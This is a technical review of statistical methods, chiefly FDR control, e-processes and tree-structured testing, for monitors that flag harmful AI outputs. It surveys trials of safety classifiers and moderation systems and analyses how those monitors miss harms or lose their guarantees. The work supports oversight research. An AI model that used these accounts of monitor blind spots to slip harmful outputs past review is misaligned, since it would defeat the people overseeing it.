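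The adjusted p-values that Bates and colleagues developed help with repeated audits because they are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. If harmless traffic stays the same, a set that gives valid p-values in January still does in December, so the developer takes the 10% risk once and not at every audit. If we treat the calibration set as fixed, independent outputs also have independent p-values, which is the condition LORD++ needs for online testing. LORD++ would then control the FDR at 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets. This is a deduction from the two results and not a published theorem. It also gives no guarantee for the other 10% of sets, so the FDR averaged over all sets is only guaranteed to be at most 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

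### More evidence on an old question

A hypothesis in a rate tree is about how often a model behaves in a certain way, so a team can always test it further by labelling more outputs. But a team that keeps checking an ordinary p-value each week, stopping only when it is small enough, is certain to reject a true null eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

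An e-process avoids this. It is a running measure of evidence, E(1), E(2), …, whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis *at any stopping time*. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the information available so far, such as "stop when the evidence reaches 20 or the money runs out". Ville's inequality then states that, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(E(t) ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

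A team can therefore check the evidence after every output and reject at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

For example, suppose the null is "at most 0.1% of outputs contain threats", and the team bets that the true rate is 0.3%. Each threat multiplies the evidence by 0.003/0.001 = 3, and each threat-free output multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. After 3,000 independent outputs with nine threats, the evidence is about 49. If there were only three threats, the average number at a 0.1% rate, it would be about 0.07.

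When there are many hypotheses, the team can run an e-process for each and apply e-BH to the current values at every step. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that this procedure controls the FDR at any stopping time, even one that depends on the flags, such as "stop at 100 flags". But every e-process has to be valid for stopping rules that use information from all the hypotheses, and an e-process built for a single hypothesis may be valid only for rules that use its own data.

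The counterexample has two streams of coin tosses. In the first, a gambler bets on heads with a fair coin. Heads multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5. The second stream reveals each of these tosses one step early. If the gambler takes the second toss only when it will be heads, the evidence has an expected value of 1.25 instead of 1. A safety team could do something similar by accident if it has already scored next week's sample for threats and uses those scores to decide when to stop the slower audit for gore.

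Wang and colleagues rule this out on the condition that an output's results don't depend on the results for earlier outputs, given what was known about the output beforehand, such as its topic. The results for different harms in the same output can depend on each other in any way. A team that checks each output for every harm at the same time should usually meet this condition if the outputs are independent. Turns from the same conversation could violate it, so the team might count each conversation as a single observation.

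If the condition fails, the FDR can exceed its target by as much as it does for BH under the worst kind of dependence. One remedy is to replace each e-process with √M − 1, where M is its highest value so far. This works with any outside information but loses a lot of evidence, for example by reducing a peak of 120 to about 10.

### When new data removes a flag

E-processes can fall as well as rise, so a flag that e-BH raises in March can disappear in April. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that nobody should have to regret collecting more data. At α = 0.10 with two hypotheses, e-BH flags one if its e-value is at least 20 and both if each e-value is at least 10. Suppose the e-values are 12 for threats and 8 for gore, and a week later they are 8 for threats and 12 for gore. E-BH flags nothing in either week. If the team had stopped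 collecting data on threats after the first week, e-BH would now flag both, because both e-values would be 12.

Using the highest value each e-process has reached would fix this, but those maxima are not e-values. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed two dependent e-processes for which e-BH on the maxima has an FDR of about 1.08α. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, the FDR of this method stayed below the target. Replacing each maximum M with √M − 1 restores the guarantee in all cases but appreciably reduces power.

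If the team controls which data it collects, it can use a less demanding solution. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, prove that e-BH never withdraws a flag if the team stops gathering evidence on each hypothesis once e-BH flags it. The e-values of flagged hypotheses then stay fixed, and changes in the others can only add flags.

### Scoring the same output again

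Running the same classifier on the same output again usually adds no new evidence, unlike collecting more data on a model's habits. Suppose a classifier assigns an e-value of 4 to 25% of threat-free outputs and zero to the rest. Its expected value for these outputs is 0.25 × 4 = 1, the maximum allowed for an e-value. If a developer runs the classifier five times on an output, gets 4 each time and multiplies the results, the evidence becomes 4⁵ = 1,024, although the developer has learned nothing new. The product's expected value for threat-free outputs is 0.25 × 1,024 = 256. With the usual limit of 10 for a single test at the 10% level, the monitor would flag 25% of threat-free outputs.

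The average of the five readings is still 4, and it is a valid e-value. Multiplying is valid only if each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones, a condition that averaging does not need. Tavyrikov and colleagues cite a proof that weighted averages are the only efficient way to combine e-values when nothing is known about their dependence. Multiplying repeated readings does not produce an e-process, so appealing to e-processes does not remove the difficulty.

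A newer classifier may detect a veiled threat that the old one missed, but it will share many of the old one's mistakes, so its evidence is only partly new. The developer can average the two e-values, using weights chosen in advance, such as 0.2 for the old classifier and 0.8 for the new one. To multiply them instead, the developer would have to calibrate the new classifier on threat-free outputs that received similar scores from the old one, so that the second e-value measured only what the new classifier adds.

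The same caution applies to p-values. If a developer runs BH at 10% with five versions of a classifier and keeps every flag, the FDR for the combined list can be as high as 50%. Running each version at 2% would limit it to 10%. No correction is needed if the developer decides in advance to report only the newest version's flags, but choosing the version with the most interesting flags is another form of selection and does require one.

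### Changing the target or the categories afterwards

A team may set a target of 5%, find only two flags and decide that 20% would be acceptable after all. BH gives no guarantee for a level chosen this way. E-BH does give one, though it is weaker than ordinary FDR control. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use e-BH with conformal e-values to produce a menu of possible selections, each with its own level. Whichever one the user picks,

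E[FDP / chosen level] ≤ 1.

The team can choose α after seeing the e-values, because the earlier proof for e-BH bounds the FDP by α times a quantity that does not depend on α and averages at most 1. Suppose four of ten outputs have e-values of 50, 40, 20 and 5, and the rest have e-values of zero. The team could flag two outputs at a level of 12.5%, three at 16.7% or four at 50%, choosing after it sees how many reviewers are available.

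Zhu and Simeone show that the average level chosen is approximately an upper bound on the FDR, but the approximation can be poor when the level varies widely. For example, a team might choose 5% half the time and make no wrong flags, and choose 50% the other half and have every flag be wrong. The proportion of flags that are wrong, divided by the chosen level, then averages 1, as the guarantee allows. However, the FDR is 50%, while the average level is only 27.5%.

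These guarantees do not cover changes to the list of hypotheses. Suppose a team tests 100 categories of harm, all of them absent, and then keeps only the ten with the smallest p-values. BH at 10% on the shortened list would flag the smallest p-value if it were at most 0.01, which happens 63% of the time with 100 independent tests. Adding a category causes a similar problem if the team got the idea from the outputs it is testing. A team that notices an unlisted harm while reading flagged outputs should test the new category on outputs it has not yet seen.

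### Audits that choose what to check next

Several studies from 2026 use e-processes to decide where to collect evidence. At each step, the method of Lin and colleagues calculates how quickly the evidence for each hypothesis has been growing, adds random noise that shrinks as data accumulates, and samples the hypothesis with the highest result. It uses e-BH to choose which hypotheses to flag, and the FDR guarantee holds at any stopping time.

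They tested this on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text from a particular language model. Each run used 500 texts from the small model OPT-1.3B, drawn from pools in which 20% were watermarked. At each step, the method could read one more word fragment from any text. Over 500 runs with a target FDR of 10%, it found many more watermarked texts than random selection did for the same amount of reading. A greedy method that always read the text with the most evidence did better at first because it quickly finished the obvious cases, but it fell behind later. A safety team might use the same approach to decide which harm category to label next.

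Zhou and colleagues study audits in which the auditor searches for weak spots, choosing which cases to test and when to stop as the audit proceeds. They test two hypotheses in parallel. The first is that the system performs adequately on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases, and rejecting it reveals a failure. The second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a subgroup on which the system fails, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

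The first experiment simulated a system that did worse on chemistry questions than on others in the GPQA exam set, and repeated each audit 100 times. An auditor given the weak spot in advance could prove the failure with 15–25 labelled answers. Adaptive auditors, which had to learn where to look, needed more, but did much better than those with a fixed sampling plan, which often passed the faulty system. The second experiment used a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall, but ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. These audits limit the chance of a false conclusion about the whole system, not the FDR across a list of categories. How convincing a pass is also depends on how good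 the auditor is at finding failures.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine e-processes from many data streams into a single alarm. The null hypothesis is that the system works as intended on every stream, which resembles the null at the top node of a rate tree. The product of the streams' e-processes is valid in this setting if the streams are independent, because each stream contains different data.

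| Streams with a problem, out of 250 | Fastest methods | Slowest methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Average, Bonferroni | Product, which had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps |
| 30% | All similar, at roughly 140–200 steps | None clearly |
| 75% | Product, within about 50 steps | Average, Bonferroni |

These results come from 1,000 simulations at a significance level of 1%. A "balanced" test, which takes half the average plus half the product, was nearly as fast as the fastest method in every setting. Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern with ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images. When its predictions were noticeably biased for eight of ten types of image, the product and the balanced test detected the bias first. After a correction left only colon endoscopy images biased, the average and Bonferroni were fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast.

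For a harm monitor, the average is usually the safer choice. Most harms are rare, so only a few nodes will have evidence against them, and scores for different harms in the same output are seldom independent. After an alarm at the top node, the team would still need e-BH or a tree procedure to find out which harm caused it.

### What is proved for trees over time?

The closest published result for a stream of new outputs is Wang and Dai's *Online multi-layer FDR control* (2025). It extends alpha-investing, LOND and LORD to hypotheses that belong to groups in several layers. The p-filter of Barber and Ramdas also uses layered groups, but Wang and Dai's procedure decides on each hypothesis as it arrives. It flags a new output and its groups if and only if the output passes a threshold in every layer where its group does not yet have a flag.

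Suppose a monitor uses LOND with two layers, one for individual outputs and one for harm categories. It has flagged three outputs, all for violence, and the next value of β is 0.001 in both layers. The output threshold is 0.001 × (3 + 1) = 0.004 and the category threshold is 0.001 × (1 + 1) = 0.002. An output tested for fraud would add a new category to the report, so its p-value must be below 0.002, while another output tested for violence only needs a p-value below 0.004.

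Wang and Dai prove that the LOND version controls the FDR in every layer at all times, while alpha-investing controls only the mFDR. LORD controls the mFDR at all times and the FDR at the moment of each discovery. The proofs require that, given the relevant history, the chance of a wrong flag is no higher than the test's threshold. P-values from a shared calibration set may not meet this requirement. The method doesn't work from the top down, so it can't skip the narrow tests, and it doesn't control the selective FDR.

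Two guarantees for the selective FDR follow from results already described, though neither appears to have been published. The first applies to a fixed tree in which evidence builds up at every node, such as a rate tree. The earlier argument for e-BH on a tree holds for any valid e-values, and a stopped e-process is a valid e-value if its stopping rule uses only permitted information. The team could therefore stop at any time and still control the selective FDR at each level. The second applies to a known number of batches. If a team runs TreeBH at q/12 in each of twelve months, the expected values of the twelve selective FDPs at any level add up to at most q, as long as the conditions that Bogomolov and colleagues set for TreeBH hold every month. The average over the months with flags is then also at most q.

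| Setting | Guarantee | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree, growing evidence, e-BH in each family | Selective FDR at any stopping time | Follows from existing results |
| Known number of batches, TreeBH at a divided level | Average selective FDR over the batches with flags | Follows from existing results |
| Endless stream, several layers, multi-layer LOND | FDR in each layer | Proved, if p-values are valid given the history |
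| Endless stream, top-down testing, final decisions | Selective FDR | No proof found |
| Old outputs scored again by related classifiers | Depends on how the scores are combined | Averages of e-values are valid, products generally are not |

Top-down testing on an endless stream is the setting closest to a live monitor. TreeBH sets the level for a family of subcategories based on how many categories it flags. In a stream, that number keeps changing after the monitor has already acted on the subcategory flags.

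## What have trials on AI systems shown?

No published trial appears to have run a tree-structured FDR procedure on harm categories. Several differently worded searches of arXiv, where much of this research first appears, found none. A company may have run one privately or published it elsewhere. The closest trials either control the FDR for a flat list of claims about a model's behaviour or control a different kind of error in detecting harmful text.

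### Searching for patterns in a model's behaviour

The largest FDR trial on generative models is of DISCO, a method that Madras and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. DISCO looks for general patterns, so its hypotheses resemble the nodes of a rate tree. A discovery agent, itself a language model, proposes claims about a second model, the target. The procedure works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a new claim or returns to one it has already tested.
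2. DISCO sends the target a batch of prompts related to the claim.
3. A statistical test on the answers produces a p-value.
4. DISCO converts the p-value to an e-value, κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. It multiplies the result into the running evidence for that claim.
5. It stops testing a claim once the evidence reaches a ceiling (50 in the main experiments) or the claim has had its maximum number of batches (three).
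6. When the query budget runs out, it applies e-BH to the final evidence for every claim it tested.

Multiplying the evidence is valid here because every batch contains new answers.

DISCO's main innovation is that its last step uses the number of claims the agent actually tests. Ordinary e-BH needs the number of hypotheses, or an upper limit on it, before testing starts. If the budget allows up to 100 claims, flagging ten of them at a 10% target requires evidence of at least 100 for each, even if the agent tests only 40. DISCO lowers that requirement to 40. This is risky because an agent that stopped proposing claims whenever a chance result looked strong would keep the list short when a false flag was likely. DISCO therefore hides the target's answers from the part of the agent that chooses claims. That part sees only the wording of earlier claims, how often DISCO has tested them, and which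 broad range their evidence falls in. Madras and colleagues also ran a version that shows the agent the exact evidence but has a weaker guarantee.

The proofs require that p-values follow a known distribution when the null is true and that each answer depend only on its own prompt. A fixed model meets the second condition, but a product that remembers earlier conversations might not. The guarantee used in the experiments holds only if no true null reaches the ceiling, and the estimated chance that one does averaged about 3%. At a 10% target, the overall FDR could therefore be as high as about 13%.

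None of the five tasks concerned harm. In the two text tasks, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes were longer in French than in English, and for situations where a model answered without hedging words. The three image tasks were about the colours of cats, how often people appeared right-handed, and whether a model could draw the mirror image of a pattern.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true habits, so Madras and colleagues checked each discovery with 100 new queries. They counted a discovery as verified if its new p-value was at most 0.05. Their main FDR estimate instead doubles the number of discoveries with new p-values above 0.5 to estimate how many are false, because a false claim's new p-value should exceed 0.5 about half the time. If three of 20 discoveries had such p-values, an estimated six would be false, giving an FDR of 30%.

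This table gives the averages for several of the methods, with a 10% target where a method has one.

| Method | FDR, text | FDR, images | Verified per run, text | Verified per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent with a research log | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The same investigator, then e-BH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive testing, e-BH with a preset limit | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
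| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Averaged over all the tasks, the five methods without statistical testing had FDRs of roughly 40% to 100%. Results on individual tasks varied much more. One method that used a Claude model as its discovery agent had an FDR of 8% on the recipe task, while several others reached 100% on particular tasks. An agent's own judgement that it has found a pattern is therefore poor evidence that the pattern is real, though it is sometimes right.

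Adding e-BH to these methods lowered their FDRs to around the target, but also reduced their true discoveries by 36% on average. Half the query budget was used for testing instead of searching. DISCO found over 60% more verified patterns than the adaptive method with a preset limit, on both text and images. When its target was tightened from 10% to 2.5%, it lost only about 8% of its verified discoveries on text and 4% on images. DISCO did much worse on the mirror-image task, with about one verified discovery per run, while the investigator without any testing found more than two.

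Some results exceeded the 10% target, nearly all from the older methods with e-BH added. On the image tasks, eight of the 15 combinations of method and task had estimated FDRs above 10%, and the highest was 29%. Many of these estimates were imprecise, but for three methods on the handedness task the whole confidence interval lay above the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some claims were not valid, verifiable hypotheses. An audit of harm could have the same problem if "threatening" meant something different when the agent tested a claim than when someone checked it.

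A simpler rule, which flags any claim as soon as its own evidence reaches 10, did about as well as DISCO on the real models, with an estimated FDR of 1%. But its FDR exceeded the target in a simulation where real patterns were rare. The simulation is probably the better guide to a harm audit, because most of the null hypotheses in an audit are likely to be true.

DISCO also produces a flat list, so "longer soup recipes in French" and "longer onion soup recipes in French" would count as two discoveries, although the second may explain the first. A tree would separate the broad finding from the narrow one and could direct the agent to search further where it had already found something. But the earlier argument for e-BH on a tree assumes that the designer fixes every family's size in advance, and DISCO's agent invents claims as it goes, so using DISCO with a tree would need a new proof.

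Trials on single outputs have used similar statistics. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that decides which AI-generated labels to accept without human checking, while limiting the share of accepted labels that are wrong. The method kept that share within its target on image classification and question answering. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies a version of BH to several scores of the same output to decide whether it is a hallucination. Its guarantee covers only the false alarm rate, not the false discovery rate, because all the tests concern one output.

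### Alarms for harmful conversations

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the task of a harm monitor. Its system checks a safety score repeatedly as a model writes or a conversation proceeds, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The threshold is set using a calibration set of labelled conversations. With 999 safe conversations and a 5% limit on false alarms, for example, the system uses the highest threshold that wrongly flags no more than 49 of them, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%. A stricter version keeps the false alarm rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%.

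Both versions were tested on two datasets. The first contained red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored these after every turn. The second, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, which a small Qwen model scored as the text appeared. False alarm rates stayed within their limits on both datasets. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in FineHarm but less than 80% of the harmful red-teaming conversations. The Qwen model had been trained on other examples from FineHarm, so its near-perfect result may not carry over to unfamiliar traffic.

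Schirmer and colleagues also tested two versions of a rival monitor, e-valuator, which uses sequential tests. One version broke its bound at limits of 5% and 10%, though on maths problems rather than harmful text. Its guarantee requires the true ratio between how likely a series of scores is for wrong answers and for right ones, but classifiers only estimate that ratio. Estimation error is a plausible cause of the failure, and it could also invalidate the e-values in a tree. The simple threshold also caught problems earlier than e-valuator, which matters if an alarm is meant to stop a model mid-answer.

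This method limits the false alarm rate, not the FDR. Apart from ties, the threshold in the example flags every conversation whose lowest safety score gives a conformal p-value of at most 0.05, no matter how rare harm is. If it caught 80% of harmful conversations, about 6% of its flags would be wrong when half of all conversations were harmful, and about 98% would be wrong when one in a thousand were.

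A tree of hypotheses could show reviewers which harm triggered a flag. But TreeBH needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it could not stop an answer halfway through. It would be better suited to reviewing conversations after they end.

### A low false alarm rate with many wrong flags

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the false alarm rate and the share of flags that are wrong. They used emails rather than AI outputs, though both have a similar imbalance between harmful and harmless items. They calibrated three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails to detect phishing and spam while flagging at most 1% of legitimate emails. The best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model, flagged 0.6% of legitimate emails and caught 99.5% of the unwanted ones. Yet when only 2% of emails were unwanted, about 22% of its flags were wrong.

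The trial also shows how coarse scores limit a monitor. When prompted for a phishing probability, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different values and GPT-4o returned ten. A threshold chosen on validation data gave Claude a false alarm rate of 4%, four times the target. Conformal calibration lowered that rate to 0.8% but cut recall from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 89% to 56%.

Rare harms need far stricter limits than 1%. At a limit of 0.1%, BERT caught 97% of unwanted emails, but Claude caught only 4%. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs with some randomness made the scores finer and raised its recall at the 1% limit to 73%, from 29% for a single such run. A developer planning a deep tree should therefore check how many distinct scores its classifier produces near the top of the range.

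The guarantee also depended on the source of the emails. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, its false alarm rate reached 2.1%, above the 1% target.

Phishing made up only 29% of the unwanted emails, and the classifiers did not distinguish it from spam. A small tree, with "unwanted" above "phishing" and "spam", would let a company treat the two differently. Applying BH at the top of the tree would also replace the fixed false alarm limit with a limit on the expected share of wrong flags.

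### Certifying a model's answers

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) try to prevent harmful answers instead of flagging them afterwards. A safety classifier checks each claim, usually about a sentence long, as the model finishes it. If the claim looks unsafe, the system generates it again. Kang and colleagues then calculate an upper bound on the average risk of the answers, which holds with a chosen probability. They can also test many settings of the system and keep those that meet a risk limit, while controlling the family-wise error rate across all the settings.

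In tests on prompts designed to make Llama models misbehave, the measured risk stayed below the limit in every setting evaluated against a 10% limit. Risk was defined as one minus the probability, according to the classifier, that the answer is safe. If the classifier misses a kind of harm, both the bound and the measured risk will be too low. The trial therefore supports the statistics but does not show that people would judge less than 10% of the answers harmful.

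The classifier distinguishes categories such as violence and hate, but the calculation combines them into a single score. A rate tree could set a limit for each category and show which one had exceeded it. It would need human labels at each node to avoid missing the same harms the classifier misses.

### A tree that controls something else

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial of a tree-structured guarantee on language models. The tree groups multiple-choice questions by subject and then by difficulty. Each node has its own confidence threshold, and the model abstains when its confidence is too low. The method aims to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10% in every group at once, using a Bonferroni correction across the nodes.

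With a single threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. On one exam set, ARC Challenge, the tree had no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but it answered 22–37 percentage points fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues removed the difficulty level, the violation rate rose to 11%, so the finer groups helped. On a harder exam set, one of the same two models abstained from every question, and the other still exceeded the limit slightly.

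Salem and colleagues' tree works upwards from the leaves. A question goes first to its narrowest group, and passes to a broader one if the narrow threshold rejects it. The broader node gets mostly harder questions, so they calibrate it on those alone. Similarly, a test for threats that runs only on outputs flagged as harassment needs to be calibrated on those outputs. The version they deployed uses the same data to set the thresholds and to work out which questions reach each node. This adds a possible error that averaged under 1% but could in the worst case be about 34 percentage points on the small ARC set. Splitting the data between the two steps removes that error but leaves less data for each node.

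| Trial | Tested on | Error it limits | What a tree of harms would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Claims about text and image models | FDR on one list | Separate broad and narrow findings |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Harmful conversations, maths answers | False alarm rate | The type of harm, and a limit on wrong flags |
| Bista and colleagues | Phishing and spam emails | False alarm rate | Separate flags for phishing and spam |
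| Kang and colleagues | Answers to adversarial prompts | Average risk, as scored by a classifier | A risk limit for each harm |
| Salem and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Error rate in every group at once | FDR control, which may require less abstaining |

### An experiment that could test TreeBH

A direct test needs outputs with several harm labels each. Mo and colleagues' GuardZoo benchmark is a reasonable choice because about a third of its unsafe conversations have more than one label. Researchers could sort its 15 categories into five broad groups of three, provided they fix the groups before looking at any scores. The classifier should score each harm separately and should not have been trained on any of GuardZoo's nine source datasets.

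Each run would draw a batch of 500 conversations and use about 15,000 of the remaining ones for calibration. A test for threats would use calibration conversations that contain no threats but otherwise have the same mix as the batch. The tree would be a queue tree, with broad groups at the top, then the 15 harms, then single conversations. Repeating the random split 1,000 times would average out chance differences between calibration sets.

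Four kinds of batch would answer different questions.

| Batch | Question |
|---|---|
| No listed harms | Does TreeBH at 10% flag more than one clean batch in ten? |
| Three related harms and one isolated harm | Which harms become easier or harder to find? |
| Unsafe conversations drawn at random, with all their labels | Does the guarantee survive ordinary overlap? |
| The same conversations, with harms assigned to groups at random | Does the taxonomy itself help? |

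Suppose the second kind of batch contains 15 conversations for each of the three harms in one group, and five for a single harm in another. If TreeBH and flat BH both found all 50 at a 10% target, TreeBH's p-value threshold would be 0.0012 for the related harms and 0.00013 for the isolated one, while flat BH's would be 0.00067 for both. TreeBH should therefore find more of the common, related harms than flat BH and miss more of the isolated one. With 15,000 calibration conversations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00007, just low enough to test this prediction. Testing it at a realistic rate of one harmful conversation in a thousand would require a much larger dataset.

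The main comparison is with flat BH. The experiment should also include a fixed 1% threshold, the version of TreeBH for arbitrary dependence, and e-BH on the tree. Another possible baseline is to run BH separately for each harm and combine the flags, but *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* shows that combining separate selections in this way can lose FDR control. *Decision Making for Hierarchical Multi-label Classification with Multidimensional Local Precision Rate* (Ye, 2022) ranks every pair of an item and a label by a measure of local precision. If the measure is exact, a broad label never ranks below the narrower ones beneath it. The experiment could compare this ranking with TreeBH at the same number of flags.

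Another variant would use a fixed threshold for the broad groups and control errors only at the levels below them. The general procedure of Bogomolov and colleagues allows this because it lets a designer apply a plain selection rule at some levels. Testing this variant would show whether the simpler calibration of a fixed threshold is worth giving up error control for the broad groups.

For every method, the researchers should report the selective FDR at each level, the overall share of wrong flags, and the share of harmful conversations found, with isolated harms counted separately. Flat BH and TreeBH control different errors, so comparing them at the same nominal 10% could be unfair. The researchers should also compare them after adjusting their targets so that both have the same measured share of wrong flags. People who do not know which method raised a flag should then recheck the apparent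 mistakes, because language models produced most of GuardZoo's labels.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests audits that look for bias against combinations of personal attributes, using some datasets with planted effects and others with none. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) found more of the planted effects than a Bonferroni correction did, but with much lower precision. This shows why error matters as well as detection, since counting only the effects found would have made BH look better than it was.

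A separate test should calibrate on some of GuardZoo's source datasets and use others for the batches, since live traffic also changes. Reweighting the calibration data might help, but Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that BH can exceed its target when it uses reweighted conformal p-values. Lim's bound on the excess is smaller when the calibration set is large relative to the batch. A failure in this test could come from the change in traffic rather than from the tree.

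Several results would count against TreeBH. If it flagged more than about 120 of 1,000 clean batches, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and developers should not rely on its 10% guarantee for that classifier. The version for arbitrary dependence might still work if the individual p-values were valid. If TreeBH kept its error rates but found no more harmful conversations than flat BH at the same measured error, its only remaining advantage would be error control over the broad categories. If randomly assigned groups did as well as the real ones, the taxonomy would not be improving detection. If TreeBH caught more related harms but missed many more isolated ones, a team most worried about a rare, severe harm would have good reason to test for it separately.

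## Which harms can still be missed when false flags are controlled?

FDR control limits the share of flags that are wrong, but not the number of harms a monitor misses. A monitor that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. In a batch with 1,000 harmful outputs, a monitor with 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones has an FDP of 10%, and so does a monitor with nine correct flags and one wrong one. The first misses 100 harmful outputs and the second misses 991. The FDP also ignores severity, so a correct flag on an insult counts as much as one on bomb-making instructions.

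### Ten moderation systems and 68 real incidents

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, collected 68 conversations from publicly reported incidents in which a chatbot misbehaved, and wrote a safe version of each. They then ran ten moderation systems on both sets.

| System | Incidents missed, of 68 | Safe conversations flagged, of 68 | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
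| Perspective | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 44 | 12 | 33% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 39 | 12 | 29% |
| Mistral Moderation | 39 | 19 | 40% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 | 33% |
| Lakera | 30 | 33 | 46% |
| LangChain's evaluator | 21 | 8 | 15% |
| LLM Guard | 16 | 35 | 40% |

The two systems with no wrong flags missed roughly nine in ten incidents. The last column shows the share of flags that were wrong, although Le Jeune and colleagues call it a false positive rate. LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, so its false alarm rate was 51%, higher than its figure in that column.

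These figures are a poor guide to how the systems rank today, because they describe versions from early 2025 and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating so few incidents as a quantitative benchmark. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a classifier cannot reliably detect without a source of facts. Others involved harms to the company running the chatbot, such as unauthorised promises to customers, which generic filters often miss. General-purpose models did much better when the researchers gave them the study's list of hazards. GPT-4o missed seven incidents and raised five false flags, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed eight and raised three. Some of the misses therefore probably occurred because the taxonomies left out the harm in question, and changing the FDR target cannot fix that.

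### How a broad category can hide a narrow harm

Testing from the top down creates another way to miss harm, because TreeBH never tests the children of a category it has not flagged. Suppose a tree has ten broad categories with 100 subcategories each, and the target is 10%. Under weapons, the nerve agents subcategory has a p-value of 0.001 and the other 99 have p-values near 1. The Simes rule gives weapons a p-value of

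0.001 × 100/1 = 0.1.

If TreeBH flags no other category, the limit for weapons is 0.10 × 1/10 = 0.01. The weapons category fails, so TreeBH never tests nerve agents. A value of 0.1 could pass only if TreeBH flagged all ten categories.

The Simes value correctly reflects weak evidence that the batch contains some weapons harm. If the batch contained none of the 100 harms and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.001 or lower about 10% of the time. But the Simes rule treats all 100 subcategories alike, while a safety team may care far more about nerve agents than about the rest. Fisher's method would do even worse, giving weapons a p-value close to 1, because the 99 large p-values would outweigh the small one.

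Flat BH would also miss nerve agents if nothing else in the batch were harmful, since a single flag among 1,000 subcategories requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. The two procedures differ when other harms are present. If nine kinds of harassment have much smaller p-values, the flat BH limit at rank ten is 0.10 × 10/1,000 = 0.001, so flat BH flags nerve agents. TreeBH flags harassment, but this raises the limit for weapons only to 0.02, so TreeBH still misses nerve agents.

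*A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses* (Li, Hu and Satten, 2019) avoids the problem by testing the leaves first. The method divides the error target among the levels in proportion to their number of nodes, so the leaves in this tree would get about 99% of it. It then tests each parent using only the children it has not yet flagged, so several weak signals can add up. A lone leaf would still need a p-value of about 0.0001 to be flagged, but no parent could block it. The proof requires the p-value of each true null to be independent of all the others at its level, which is unlikely for harm scores.

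Top-down testing can make up for hidden leaves by finding more harms elsewhere, but one prominent piece of evidence for this no longer supports it. In *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order*, Bowers, Kim and Chen (2026) looked for the groups of students who benefited in 25 education trials, while limiting the family-wise error rate. They originally reported 42 detections from top-down testing and 34 from testing every group directly. After a referee found errors, they published a correction in August 2026 stating that at most 33 of the 42 would remain.

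### Making room for severe harms

A designer can make a severe harm easier to flag, but this makes the design worse in other ways. This table shows the highest p-value at which several designs would flag nerve agents if no other harm were present.

| Design | Highest p-value flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TreeBH | 0.0001 | None |
| Weight of 10 within the weapons family | 0.001 | Thresholds for the 99 siblings fall by 9% |
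| New top-level category for five severe harms | 0.0018 | Thresholds for other harms fall by about 9% |
| Separate 2% budget for ten severe harms | 0.002 | Thresholds for other harms fall by 20% |
| Direct test at 0.01, outside the FDR limit | 0.01 | A false flag in up to 1% of clean batches for each harm tested this way |

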